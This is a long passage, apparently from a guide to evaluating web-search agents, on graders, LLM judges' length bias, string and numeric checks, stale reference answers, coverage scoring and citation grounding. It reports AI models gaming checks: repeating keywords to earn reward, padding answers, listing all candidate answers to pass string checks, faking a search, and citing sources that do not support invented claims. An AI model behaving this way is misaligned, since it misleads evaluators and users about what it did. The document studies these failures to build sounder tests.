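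IFBench remains harder than IFEval. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed it, reported in May that Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by several Google models at 77–78% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of a broader index of ability. In late 2026 the best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, only 0.4 points higher than in May.

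#### Exact lengths, limits and wording

Scores on IFEval and IFBench combine length with many other requirements. For length alone, Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words in LIFEBench. Their basic measure is the length deviation,

*D* = (output length − target length) / target length.

For exact targets, an answer scores 100 × *e*^(5*D*) if it is too short and 100 × *e*^(−2*D*) if it is too long, where *D* is the fractional difference from the target length (negative for short answers). An answer 10% too short gets 61 points, and one 10% too long gets 82. The penalty for excess length is smaller because a user can delete surplus text. Only three models averaged 60 or more on exact targets. Models did much better on limits. Nineteen scored above 90 on maximums, and six did on minimums. When the target was very long, models often stopped early or refused. All the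 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer work also finds that models meet a length range more often than an exact length. Zhan and colleagues asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and separately for answers of 8 to 12 words. The six models included in both main comparisons hit the exact number 47% of the time and the range 89% of the time.

The wording of the instruction also affected how often models hit the required length. Across 11 models, "Answer using exactly *N* words" produced the right length in 49% of answers, while "Use no word count except *N*" produced it in 19%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 81% to 24% and lost first place. Five people who read the second wording took it to mean exactly *N* words in 90% of cases, so unclear wording does not fully explain the models' difficulty. A tester who has to state a length requirement should therefore prefer a range in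 plain words, and try a second wording before concluding that one agent is better than another.

### Padding

A minimum length gives an agent a reason to add words. The agent in run E could pass by writing "According to the museum's website" before its answer, which does no harm, but it could also pass by writing "€14" eight times.

Pyatkin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models with rewards for following checkable instructions. One prompt asked the model to solve a math problem about a flower shop's profits, write at least 972 words and include several unrelated keywords. The model ignored the math problem and wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

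In their experiments, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge assesses the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers then added a second model that rated how well each response answered the prompt. If a response passed the instruction check, a high rating added 1 to its reward and a low rating subtracted 0.5. The trained model then scored 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval, so it kept almost half of the IFEval improvement and lost little general quality.

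Padding can raise an answer's score even when no grader counts words. Developers often train models with reward models, which score responses according to learned preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour longer responses and that LLM judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do.

### LLM judges and longer answers

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured judges' preference for longer answers by changing only the prompt. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and reports how often the model wins. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when the researchers told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

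Some of that gap may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful. To estimate how much is due to length, Dubois and colleagues fitted this model to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(*q* + *φ* tanh(*d*/*s*) + *t*),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Here *q* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *t* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *φ* is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. Setting *d* to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

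Suppose two answers are equally good, so *q* and *t* are zero. If *φ* is 1 and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the judge picks the longer answer with probability logistic(0.76), or 68%. The correction brings this back to 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, that rise could be chance (*p* = 0.07). The correction does not remove the effect of length completely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. The paper argues that many questions have no proper answer length unless the user states one.

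Newer judges differ in how answer length affects their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
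| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, GPT-4o's score amounts to two verdicts and Claude's to six, so neither is strong evidence that the model prefers short answers. When Soumik cut answers short instead of padding them, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did, and four of the five strongly favoured Markdown over plain prose with the same content.

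A tester can measure any judge's length bias using pairs with a known right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 70% when it is shorter has a bias of 20 percentage points. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes an especially hard kind of pair, in which a bare correct answer is paired with a long, well-argued wrong one. Runs E and C form a small pair of this kind, since E's five-word answer is right and C's ten-word answer is wrong.

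Judges can also become less accurate as answers get longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. On three datasets, accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter of outputs to the longest, but on another, some judges did better with longer outputs. A judge checked only on one-sentence answers may therefore do worse, or better, on a ten-page report.

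## Content checks on the answer

The last condition of the Harbour Museum test requires the final answer to contain "€14" and "1 March 2026". It correctly accepts run E and rejects run C. However, it wrongly accepts run F, in which the agent wrote that entry is "no longer €14 as of 1 March 2026", because that answer contains both strings. It would also reject the correct answer "14 euros, since 1 March 2026", which doesn't contain "€14".

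Other content checks avoid some of these errors but introduce others. The table lists the checks from simplest to most flexible.

| Check | Definition | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required string | The answer contains a given text, here "€14" | Run C, with €12, fails | Run F passes |
| Forbidden string | The answer does not contain a given text, here "€12" | Run F fails | "Entry rose from €12 to €14 on 1 March 2026" fails |
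| Pattern match | Part of the answer fits a template, here 14 with "€" or "euros" | "14 euros, since 1 March 2026" passes | "Fourteen euros, since 1 March 2026" fails |
| Date or web address present | The answer contains something in the form of a date or an address | "Adult entry costs €14" fails for lack of a date | "€14, since 1 May 2019" passes |
| Exact match | The whole answer equals the reference, here "€14, since 1 March 2026" | Run E passes | Run A fails |
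| Number within a tolerance | A number in the answer is close enough to the reference, here within 5% of 14 | "€14.00" passes | "€13.50" passes |
| LLM judge with a known answer | A language model decides whether the answer agrees with the reference | "Fourteen euros, since the first of March 2026" passes | "45 minutes on foot, then 8 by car" passes when the reference is 63 minutes in total |

### Strings and patterns

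A string check can show that an answer contains certain words, but not what those words apply to. For example, a tester who sees run F might forbid the strings "€12" and "no longer". The check would then reject the correct answer "Entry is no longer €12; it has been €14 since 1 March 2026".

A pattern allows for some rewording. This one accepts both "€14" and "14 euros":

```python
re.search(r"€ ?14(?![.,]?\d)|\b14 euros?\b", answer)
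```

The part in brackets rules out further digits, so "€140" and "€14.50" fail. Unfortunately, "€14.00" fails too, and run F still passes. Dates need even more alternatives, such as "March 1, 2026" and "2026-03-01". Some date formats are ambiguous. Most Europeans read "01/03/2026" as 1 March, while most Americans read it as 3 January.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that an agent can also pass a required-string check by guessing a simple answer or listing every possible one. They tested the second method on τ-bench. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because those tasks called for no change to the database. An agent that printed all the data passed 40% and 9.6%. The extra 2 and 3.6 percentage points came from tasks with a required string.

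*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, describes how hard such a grader is to get right. The first version looked for the correct value anywhere in the output. The second matched only whole words, but it still accepted output that began with "UNKNOWN" and mentioned the correct value later. The final version fails any output that opens by declining to answer, grades yes-or-no questions by the first "yes" or "no", and uses a fixed list of synonyms. A manual audit still found two outputs that passed even though they mentioned the correct value only as an alternative or as something that would be true later. The researchers did not count an earlier audit of 80 items as evidence for the final version because they had used it to find the bugs.

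A string check should also be limited to the final answer. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, notes that scores are inflated when the output includes reasoning that happens to mention the reference answer.

String checks can produce both false passes and false failures on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted copies of websites. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), 176 of its tasks use a required string and 45 use exact match. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in how WebArena grades text answers inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failed runs on a 165-task version under four set-ups. They judged that between 9 and 14 runs per set-up had succeeded, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The causes included strict matching and formatting rules, and the grader's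 failure to detect successful changes to a website. Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, they could not find any false passes, so the corrected scores may be too high.

Testers can avoid many false fails by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them, for example with one date format and no thousands separators. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, standardises answers before its code checks, which agree with an LLM judge 99.87% of the time.

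Code and a judge can also work in sequence. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), search answers go to an LLM judge only if they fail an exact match. This saves money and is fairly safe, because an answer identical to the reference is almost always right. The same arrangement would be a mistake if the first check were for a required string, because Run F would pass it and never reach the judge.

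Exact match works on its own when a question has one correct answer and the task specifies the format, such as "reply with the fee in euros, as a number only". The museum task doesn't specify a format, so exact match alone isn't enough there.

### Numbers and the CORE-Bench case

A numeric check takes a value *x* from the answer and accepts it if

|*x* − *r*| ≤ *t*,

where *r* is the reference and *t* the tolerance. The code first has to find the right number. In "Since 1 March 2026, adult entry has cost €14", the first number is 1.

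The tolerance should depend on the quantity. Reliable sources may differ by a few percent on a city's population, but a ticket price should match exactly. A 5% tolerance on the museum's fee is 70 cents, which is enough to accept a wrong price.

A tolerance can also be too small, as when the CORE-Bench grader refused 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The team behind the leaderboard separated the causes of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which Sayash Kapoor posted in December 2025:

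| Harness and grading | Score |
|---|---|
| Original harness, original grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the harness, original grading | 78% |
| Claude Code, with corrected grading and one task removed | 95% |

The new harness therefore accounts for about 36 of the 53 points gained, and the corrections for about 17. Only some of those 17 points came from numeric tolerances, because some tasks were also vague enough that an answer based on a valid interpretation failed, and the removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

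The tolerances were too small because of how the team set them. They had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three normally distributed results with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard interval is

*m* ± 4.97*s*.

If all three runs produce exactly the same number, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an agent that rounds the number fails.

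One remedy is to round the reference to as many decimal places as the agent gave. If the agent answers 96.12, the reference 96.124991 is rounded to 96.12 and the answer passes. The tester also has to require a minimum number of decimal places, or "96" would pass.

When the team built *CORE-Bench Hard*, the best agents scored about 20%, and the grading faults were much harder to see because weak agents produce few false fails. A false fail can only happen to a run that deserves to pass, so strict grading lowers the best agents' scores the most. The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so that score is not comparable with the other agents' automatic ones.

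### An LLM judge with a known answer

An LLM judge can compare meanings instead of characters. It receives the question, the agent's answer and the reference, and decides whether the two answers agree. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a two-step prompt. The judge first extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't an exact one. It then compares only the extracted answer with the reference. It must not solve the problem itself, and it must allow a small margin of error for numbers. In run F, the extracted fee would be €12, so a judge that followed the prompt would fail the run.

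Judges can still miss simple errors. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, although the reference answer was 63. It also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A". A line of code could have caught either mistake, so it makes sense to run simple code checks before the judge.

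Studies that compare judges with people disagree about whether judges more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test with questions about legislation, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because a correct answer was less specific than the reference, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The human raters accepted 72% of the answers and the judge 62%, so the judge's score was about ten percentage points too low.

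In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge erred mostly by being lenient. It agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of 200 verdicts and with the other on 87%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. The judge in *ListQA* (2026) graded each item in a list separately, agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, and was slightly strict overall. A judge can be too lenient or too strict, so testers have to measure both kinds of error on their own material.

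Comparing judges with each other takes less work but shows less, because it cannot reveal mistakes that all the judges make. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) had three other models regrade 3,384 answers to browsing questions. Each agreed with the original verdicts about 99% of the time, and overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the choice of judge made little difference there.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends asking judges to reason first, then either give a pass or fail or choose between two answers.

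### OpenAI's web search example

OpenAI has published a worked example of a web search test that uses this kind of judge. It has four steps.

**1. Questions and answers.** The dataset has ten queries, each with a short reference answer. One query is "who created the python programming language, beloved by data scientists everywhere", with the answer "guido van rossum". Others ask for the first man on the moon and the city with the Eiffel Tower. All ten answers are well-known facts that a modern model can give from memory.

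Some of the queries are also unclear. One reads "best library in the world, there is nothing better than a dataframe", and the expected answer is "pandas", a software library for data analysis.

**2. The run**

The model gets a search tool and an instruction to search the web for the answer. The example tests GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

**3. The judge's prompt.** The prompt tells the judge, OpenAI's o3 model, to grade the quality of a web search and say "pass" or "fail" "if the query contains the answer". Taken literally, this means checking the user's query instead of the model's answer, and it doesn't explain when to choose "fail". The judge apparently interpreted the prompt as OpenAI intended, since it passed 19 of the 20 answers.

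**4. Judge inputs.** The judge receives the query, the model's final output text and the reference answer. The prompt labels the output text "Web Search Result", but the judge receives no tool calls or web pages.

GPT-4.1 passed nine of the ten questions and GPT-4.1-mini passed all ten. A difference of one question doesn't reliably show which model searches better. GPT-4.1's failure, on the pandas question, may not have been a search error. Its output begins "It seems you're interested in both the world's", so the model may have taken "library" to mean a building.

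On the museum task, this grader could not tell runs A, B, D and G apart, because their final answers are identical. If the judge passes A and G, as it should, it will also pass B and D. Run E would probably pass too, and C should fail. The result for F is less certain, because a judge told to look for an answer that "contains" the reference might accept it.

OpenAI presents the example as a template and suggests adding harder and more varied questions. These questions would help more than a better prompt, because a model that can answer all ten questions without searching can score 100%, however good the judge is.

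### Facts that change

Every check that uses a reference answer depends on that answer still being right. If the Harbour Museum raises its fee and nobody updates the test, an agent that looks up the new price will fail and one that answers €14 from memory will pass. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, gives this as a reason not to use frozen answers for questions about current values.

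Outdated reference answers also make agents appear to get worse. If 2% of a test's answers change each month, only 78% are still right after a year. An agent that answers 90% of the questions correctly would then score about 71%.

**Dated questions.** A tester can ask for a fee on a particular day, such as 1 April 2026. The answer won't change, but the question doesn't test whether the agent can find the current fee, and later models may learn the answer in training.

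**Refreshed answers.** LiveSearch keeps each question's wording and updates the reference answer by running a stored query on professional financial data. This works where a reliable database exists. For the museum, a script would have to read the fee from the website, and a redesign could break the script. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, and lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

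**Expiry dates.** A tester can store the date of the last check with each reference answer and set a date after which the grader returns "expired" instead of a verdict. The right interval varies because answers change at different rates, as *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out. A museum's entry fee might need checking every month, and its founding date almost never. Testers have to remove some questions altogether. *Web$hell* (2026) dropped questions from WebWalkerQA, a web navigation test, if their source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer, which left 420 questions.

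**Frozen pages.** The agent can search a saved collection of pages instead of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed set of documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), people have labelled which documents are relevant to each question and which are enough to answer it. Every agent searches the same documents, so a tester can repeat the test exactly. *ChurnBench* (2026), which studies outdated data in agents' caches, accepts some loss of realism for this reason. But a frozen collection cannot show how an agent handles a live web where old and new prices appear side by side. It can also penalise an agent for using information newer than the saved pages.

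Not every subject changes quickly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked 203 technical questions about LangChain's software against a later copy of the documentation and code. The later copy still contained supporting documents for all but one question, partly because material had moved to other projects. According to the paper, the result might differ for a source such as Wikipedia.

### Coverage checks for long reports

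Matching against one known answer does not work for a ten-page report, which may be good in many different ways. A coverage check instead lists key facts that the report should contain, and a judge decides whether each one is there. The simplest score is

coverage = (listed facts that the report contains) / (all listed facts).

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting language models, describes a typical procedure. The judge receives the whole report with one item at a time and marks that item as addressed, partially addressed, not addressed or contradicted. The "contradicted" label is useful because a report can mention a fact only to deny it, as in run F. Required items and merely helpful ones are in separate categories.

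Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built a much larger coverage test, with 144 research questions and 44,102 items, or about 306 per question. In outline:

1. The researchers start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links up to three steps away, with Claude Opus 4.8 choosing which links to keep. The result is a tree of related topics.
2. For each question, they select ten main branches of the tree. The model writes a broad research question about them.
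3. The model turns every link in those branches into an item that asks whether the report covers the relationship between the two topics.
4. The agent receives only the question and writes a report.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only "satisfied" counts.

Two reports can cover the same number of items even if one touches on all ten branches and the other explores two of them thoroughly. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate breadth, *B*, which gives the branches equal weight, and depth, *D*, which is higher when a report follows a chain of related facts. The overall score for a question is √(*BD*), so a report needs both breadth and depth to score well. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 57%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51%.

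The researchers compared the judge with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 items from 12 reports, and its macro-F1 was 0.893. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for covered and uncovered items, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict. Judges did worse when a third label, for partial coverage, was added. Macro-F1 fell to 0.806 for this judge and from 0.865 to 0.630 for another, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

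Three experts also rated 72 reports without using the items. The benchmark's scores tracked their overall ratings more closely (rank correlation 0.83) than the simple share of items covered did (0.60), which suggests that the more complicated score is worth using.

A Claude model selected the items, which might favour another Claude model. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Ten cases are too few to show how much of the original lead came from using a Claude model to select the items.

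The agents also had no way to predict which 306 relationships the judge would check for, so a score of 57% does not mean that a report left out 43% of what a reader needed. Scores like this are better for comparing agents than for deciding whether one report is good enough. A pass-or-fail test should use a short list of facts that the question clearly calls for, which for a report on visiting the Harbour Museum might be the fee, the opening hours and the address.

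A coverage check tests only whether a report includes the facts on the list. An agent could include all three facts about the museum, add ten invented claims and still get full marks, so the tester also has to check whether the report's sources support its other claims.

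## Checking that the answer rests on what the search returned

Run D of the Harbour Museum task passes both the tool check and the string check, although its search for "7 + 7" contributed nothing to the answer. A relevance check catches this run only because the query has nothing to do with the museum. If the agent had instead searched for "Harbour Museum entry fee", received a list of titles and addresses with no prices, and answered €14 from memory, it would have passed all three checks even though the answer did not come from the search results.

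### Grounded, true and cited claims

A claim is grounded if something that the tools returned during the run supports it. It is true if it matches the facts, and cited if the answer names a source for it. A claim can have any one of these properties without the other two:

| Claim in the answer | What happened in the run | Grounded | True | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adult entry costs €12", with no source | The agent opened an old page with the 2023 price | Yes | No | No |
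| "Adult entry costs €14", with no source | The agent called no tools | No | Yes | No |
| "Adult entry costs €15", with the museum's address | The agent never opened the museum's page | No | No | Yes |

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, therefore gives every claim one label for whether it is grounded in the run and another for whether outside evidence verifies it, refutes it or leaves it open. The €12 claim would be grounded but refuted, so the agent needs a better source. The €14 claim would be verified but ungrounded, so the agent needs to do the research.

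### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To measure how much of an answer is grounded, a tester can:

1. split the answer into claims that can each be true or false separately;
2. find the tool result, if any, that each claim could rest on;
3. decide whether that result supports the claim;
4. calculate the share of claims with support.

The score is

grounded share = (claims that a tool result supports) / (all claims that need support).

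Splitting a sentence into separate claims prevents a half-right sentence from getting a single verdict. In an example from *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a sentence that gives a company's revenue and net income becomes two claims. For figures, the system also compares the value, unit and scale, so a source that gives "4.2 million" cannot support "4.2 billion".

The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) require a citation for facts, numbers and comparisons, but not for transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims that already have citations.

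The judge also needs rules about what counts as support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers, allows only the quoted passage as evidence. The judge can use the user's question to understand a claim but not to support it, and one contradicted point outweighs any support for the rest of the claim. The ban on outside knowledge matters for the museum task too, because a judge that checked the fee against its own knowledge might pass run B.

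| Run | Claims | What the tools returned | Grounded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adult entry costs €14; this price took effect on 1 March 2026 | The museum's page, which states both | 2/2 |
| B | Same as A | Nothing | 0/2 |
| D | Same as A | A list of pages for "7 + 7" | 0/2 |
| F | Adult entry stopped costing €14 on 1 March 2026; it now costs €12 | The museum's page, which contradicts both | 0/2 |

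Runs E and G also score 2/2 and run C scores 0/2, so requiring full support gives the right verdict on all seven runs. This result depends on the museum's page being correct and the answers addressing the question. An agent that copied out the opening hours would score 100% without answering the question.

The score for F depends on how the tester splits it into claims. A finer split could include the claim "the price changed on 1 March 2026", which the page supports, and F would then score 1/3. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore hard to compare. A tester may also want to fail any answer that contains a contradicted claim, regardless of its score.

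### Checking citations

For a cited claim, a tester can check whether the address exists, whether the agent opened it, and whether the page supports the claim. Runs B and D pass the first and third checks because the museum's page exists and gives the fee and date. A tester who opens the link will therefore find nothing wrong, and can learn only from the log that the agent never opened the page.

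**The address exists.** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links given by ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier. When a link was dead, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A dead link with an archived copy had probably gone out of date, and one without had probably never existed.

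Between 3% and 13% of links were of the second kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, but the rate for OpenAI's was only 3.5%, so lengthy research doesn't necessarily produce many invented links. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may have been real.

This fault is fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. About another 20% of links remained unclassified, often because sites blocked the tool, though most of the unclassified links in a sample worked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged.

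**The agent opened the cited page.** Code can check this by comparing the cited addresses with those in the log, after removing trivial differences such as a final slash. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used logs to discard any citation to a page that the system had never retrieved. They also took the page text from the log instead of downloading it again, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed since the run.

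**The page says what the agent claims.** This is where search agents do worst. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. Code checked each link, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was about the right subject and whether it supported the claim. The table gives six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
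|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The method may make the last column too low. The code applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it was not meant to cover. The method also counts a missing fact the same as a contradicted one.

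Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a tester who checked only those two things would have missed the decline.

Agents can also cite real scientific papers that do not support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that nearly all the papers its agents cited were real, but one LLM judge rated 11% of them as not supporting the claim, and another rated 16% that way. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text.

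#### Unsupported citations and invented claims

An unsupported citation doesn't always mean the agent made something up. Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source research systems on 20 questions and measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

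In these systems, several agents pass notes to one another before a main agent assembles the report. To find the source of each error, the researchers started from the final sentence and compared each agent's output with its own input, working backwards. They sorted the errors into four kinds:

- the agent's input did not support the sentence;
- the input supported it but had no citation itself;
- the input had a citation, but the agent left it out;
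- the agent's citations covered only part of what the sentence needed.

Only the first kind of error is invention. It accounted for about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. MS-Agent mainly needs better handling of citations, since its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. Invention accounted for 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports, where the main agent often attached a made-up statistic to a source that did not contain it. That system needs to stop inventing facts.

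AI-Q's citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 questions when its main agent was told not to use uncited information. The standard errors were between three and four points, so some or all of the gain may be due to chance. The automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

Published rates of unsupported claims vary widely. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's deep research mode lacked support in the system's own sources. The studies differed in their tests for support as well as in the systems and questions they used.

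### Errors in the support test

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The checkers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers gave continuous scores, and any two of these three had only about 27–30% of their flags in common.

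The checkers differed mainly in strictness. On 208 pairs of claims and passages labeled by humans, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted only 25% of the supported claims but rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. When set to catch the same share of unsupported claims, the three checkers with continuous scores did about equally well. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the tester also names the checker and its threshold.

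Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold from citations that people have labelled as unsupported. Suppose there are *n* of these, and the tester is willing to miss a share *α* of bad citations. The tester sorts the checker's scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". With 99 labelled citations and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold and getting a flag. This holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. It also doesn't limit how many good citations the checker flags.

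A more expensive judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with planted errors. One claim said that a Taylor series, which is used to approximate a function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook page was about Taylor series but defined them as infinite sums, so it was relevant but did not support the claim.

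Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for support (0.75) and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest (0.65), but their confidence intervals overlapped. Claude cost about 50 times as much per decision.

Judges are also better at detecting that something is wrong than at naming the fault. *GANDR* (2026) compared its tool for auditing legal answers with human labels on a sample of claims. About 80% of the claims the tool flagged deserved attention, and it flagged 87.5% of all the claims that did. But when it had to choose between "supported", "partial", "unsupported" and "miscited", it matched the human label only 46% of the time.

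### Evidence not found and evidence not used

A low grounded share does not tell a tester what to fix. The agent may never have found the right page, or it may have opened the page and reported something else, as in runs C and F. The August 2026 study *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* separates these cases. It gave six agents the same harness and search engine on BrowseComp-Plus. A wrong answer counts as

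- a retrieval gap if the agent's searches found none of the documents labelled as enough to answer the question;
- a utilization gap if they found at least one.

Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. Retrieval gaps caused 52–64% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but retrieval gaps caused most of DeepSeek's errors, while most of Kimi's came after it had found a suitable document.

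Agents that found a suitable document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not, on 366 questions where some agents found one and others didn't. The low score without a document shows that the agents could rarely answer these questions from memory.

Other benchmarks are easier to answer without search. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model with no search gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of 3,869 questions.

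Agents that had not found the evidence tended to keep looking. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as those that ended in a right one, but the extra searches mostly added nothing new. In a test on the open web with 200 questions and four of the agents, retrieval gaps made up 68–88% of errors. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had found enough evidence in this test, because nobody can label every relevant page on the web.

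The division depends partly on how the study treats unfinished runs. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, usually because it ran out of space for text. Leaving out unfinished runs lowers its share of retrieval gaps from 57% to 39%, and Kimi's from 48% to 24%.

"Found" is also a loose standard, because the search tool returned only an extract of each document, and the deciding passage may have been further down in the full text. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a more precise design. In one condition, the right page is the top search result, but the agent has to choose to open it. In another, the agent receives the deciding passage at the start. An agent that fails in the first condition but succeeds in the second can use the evidence but has trouble getting to it.

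### SearchAtlas: following evidence through a run

An agent can find good evidence and use it only in a line of research that it later abandons. SearchAtlas, a method Sang and colleagues published in September 2026, traces whether evidence reached the answer. It turns a run into a graph with nodes for the question, each query with its results, the agent's prior knowledge, and the final answer. An arrow from a query to a later query or to the answer means the agent used something the earlier query found.

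An arrow would lead from the search to the answer in run A but not in run D, where the fee and date would come from the prior-knowledge node.

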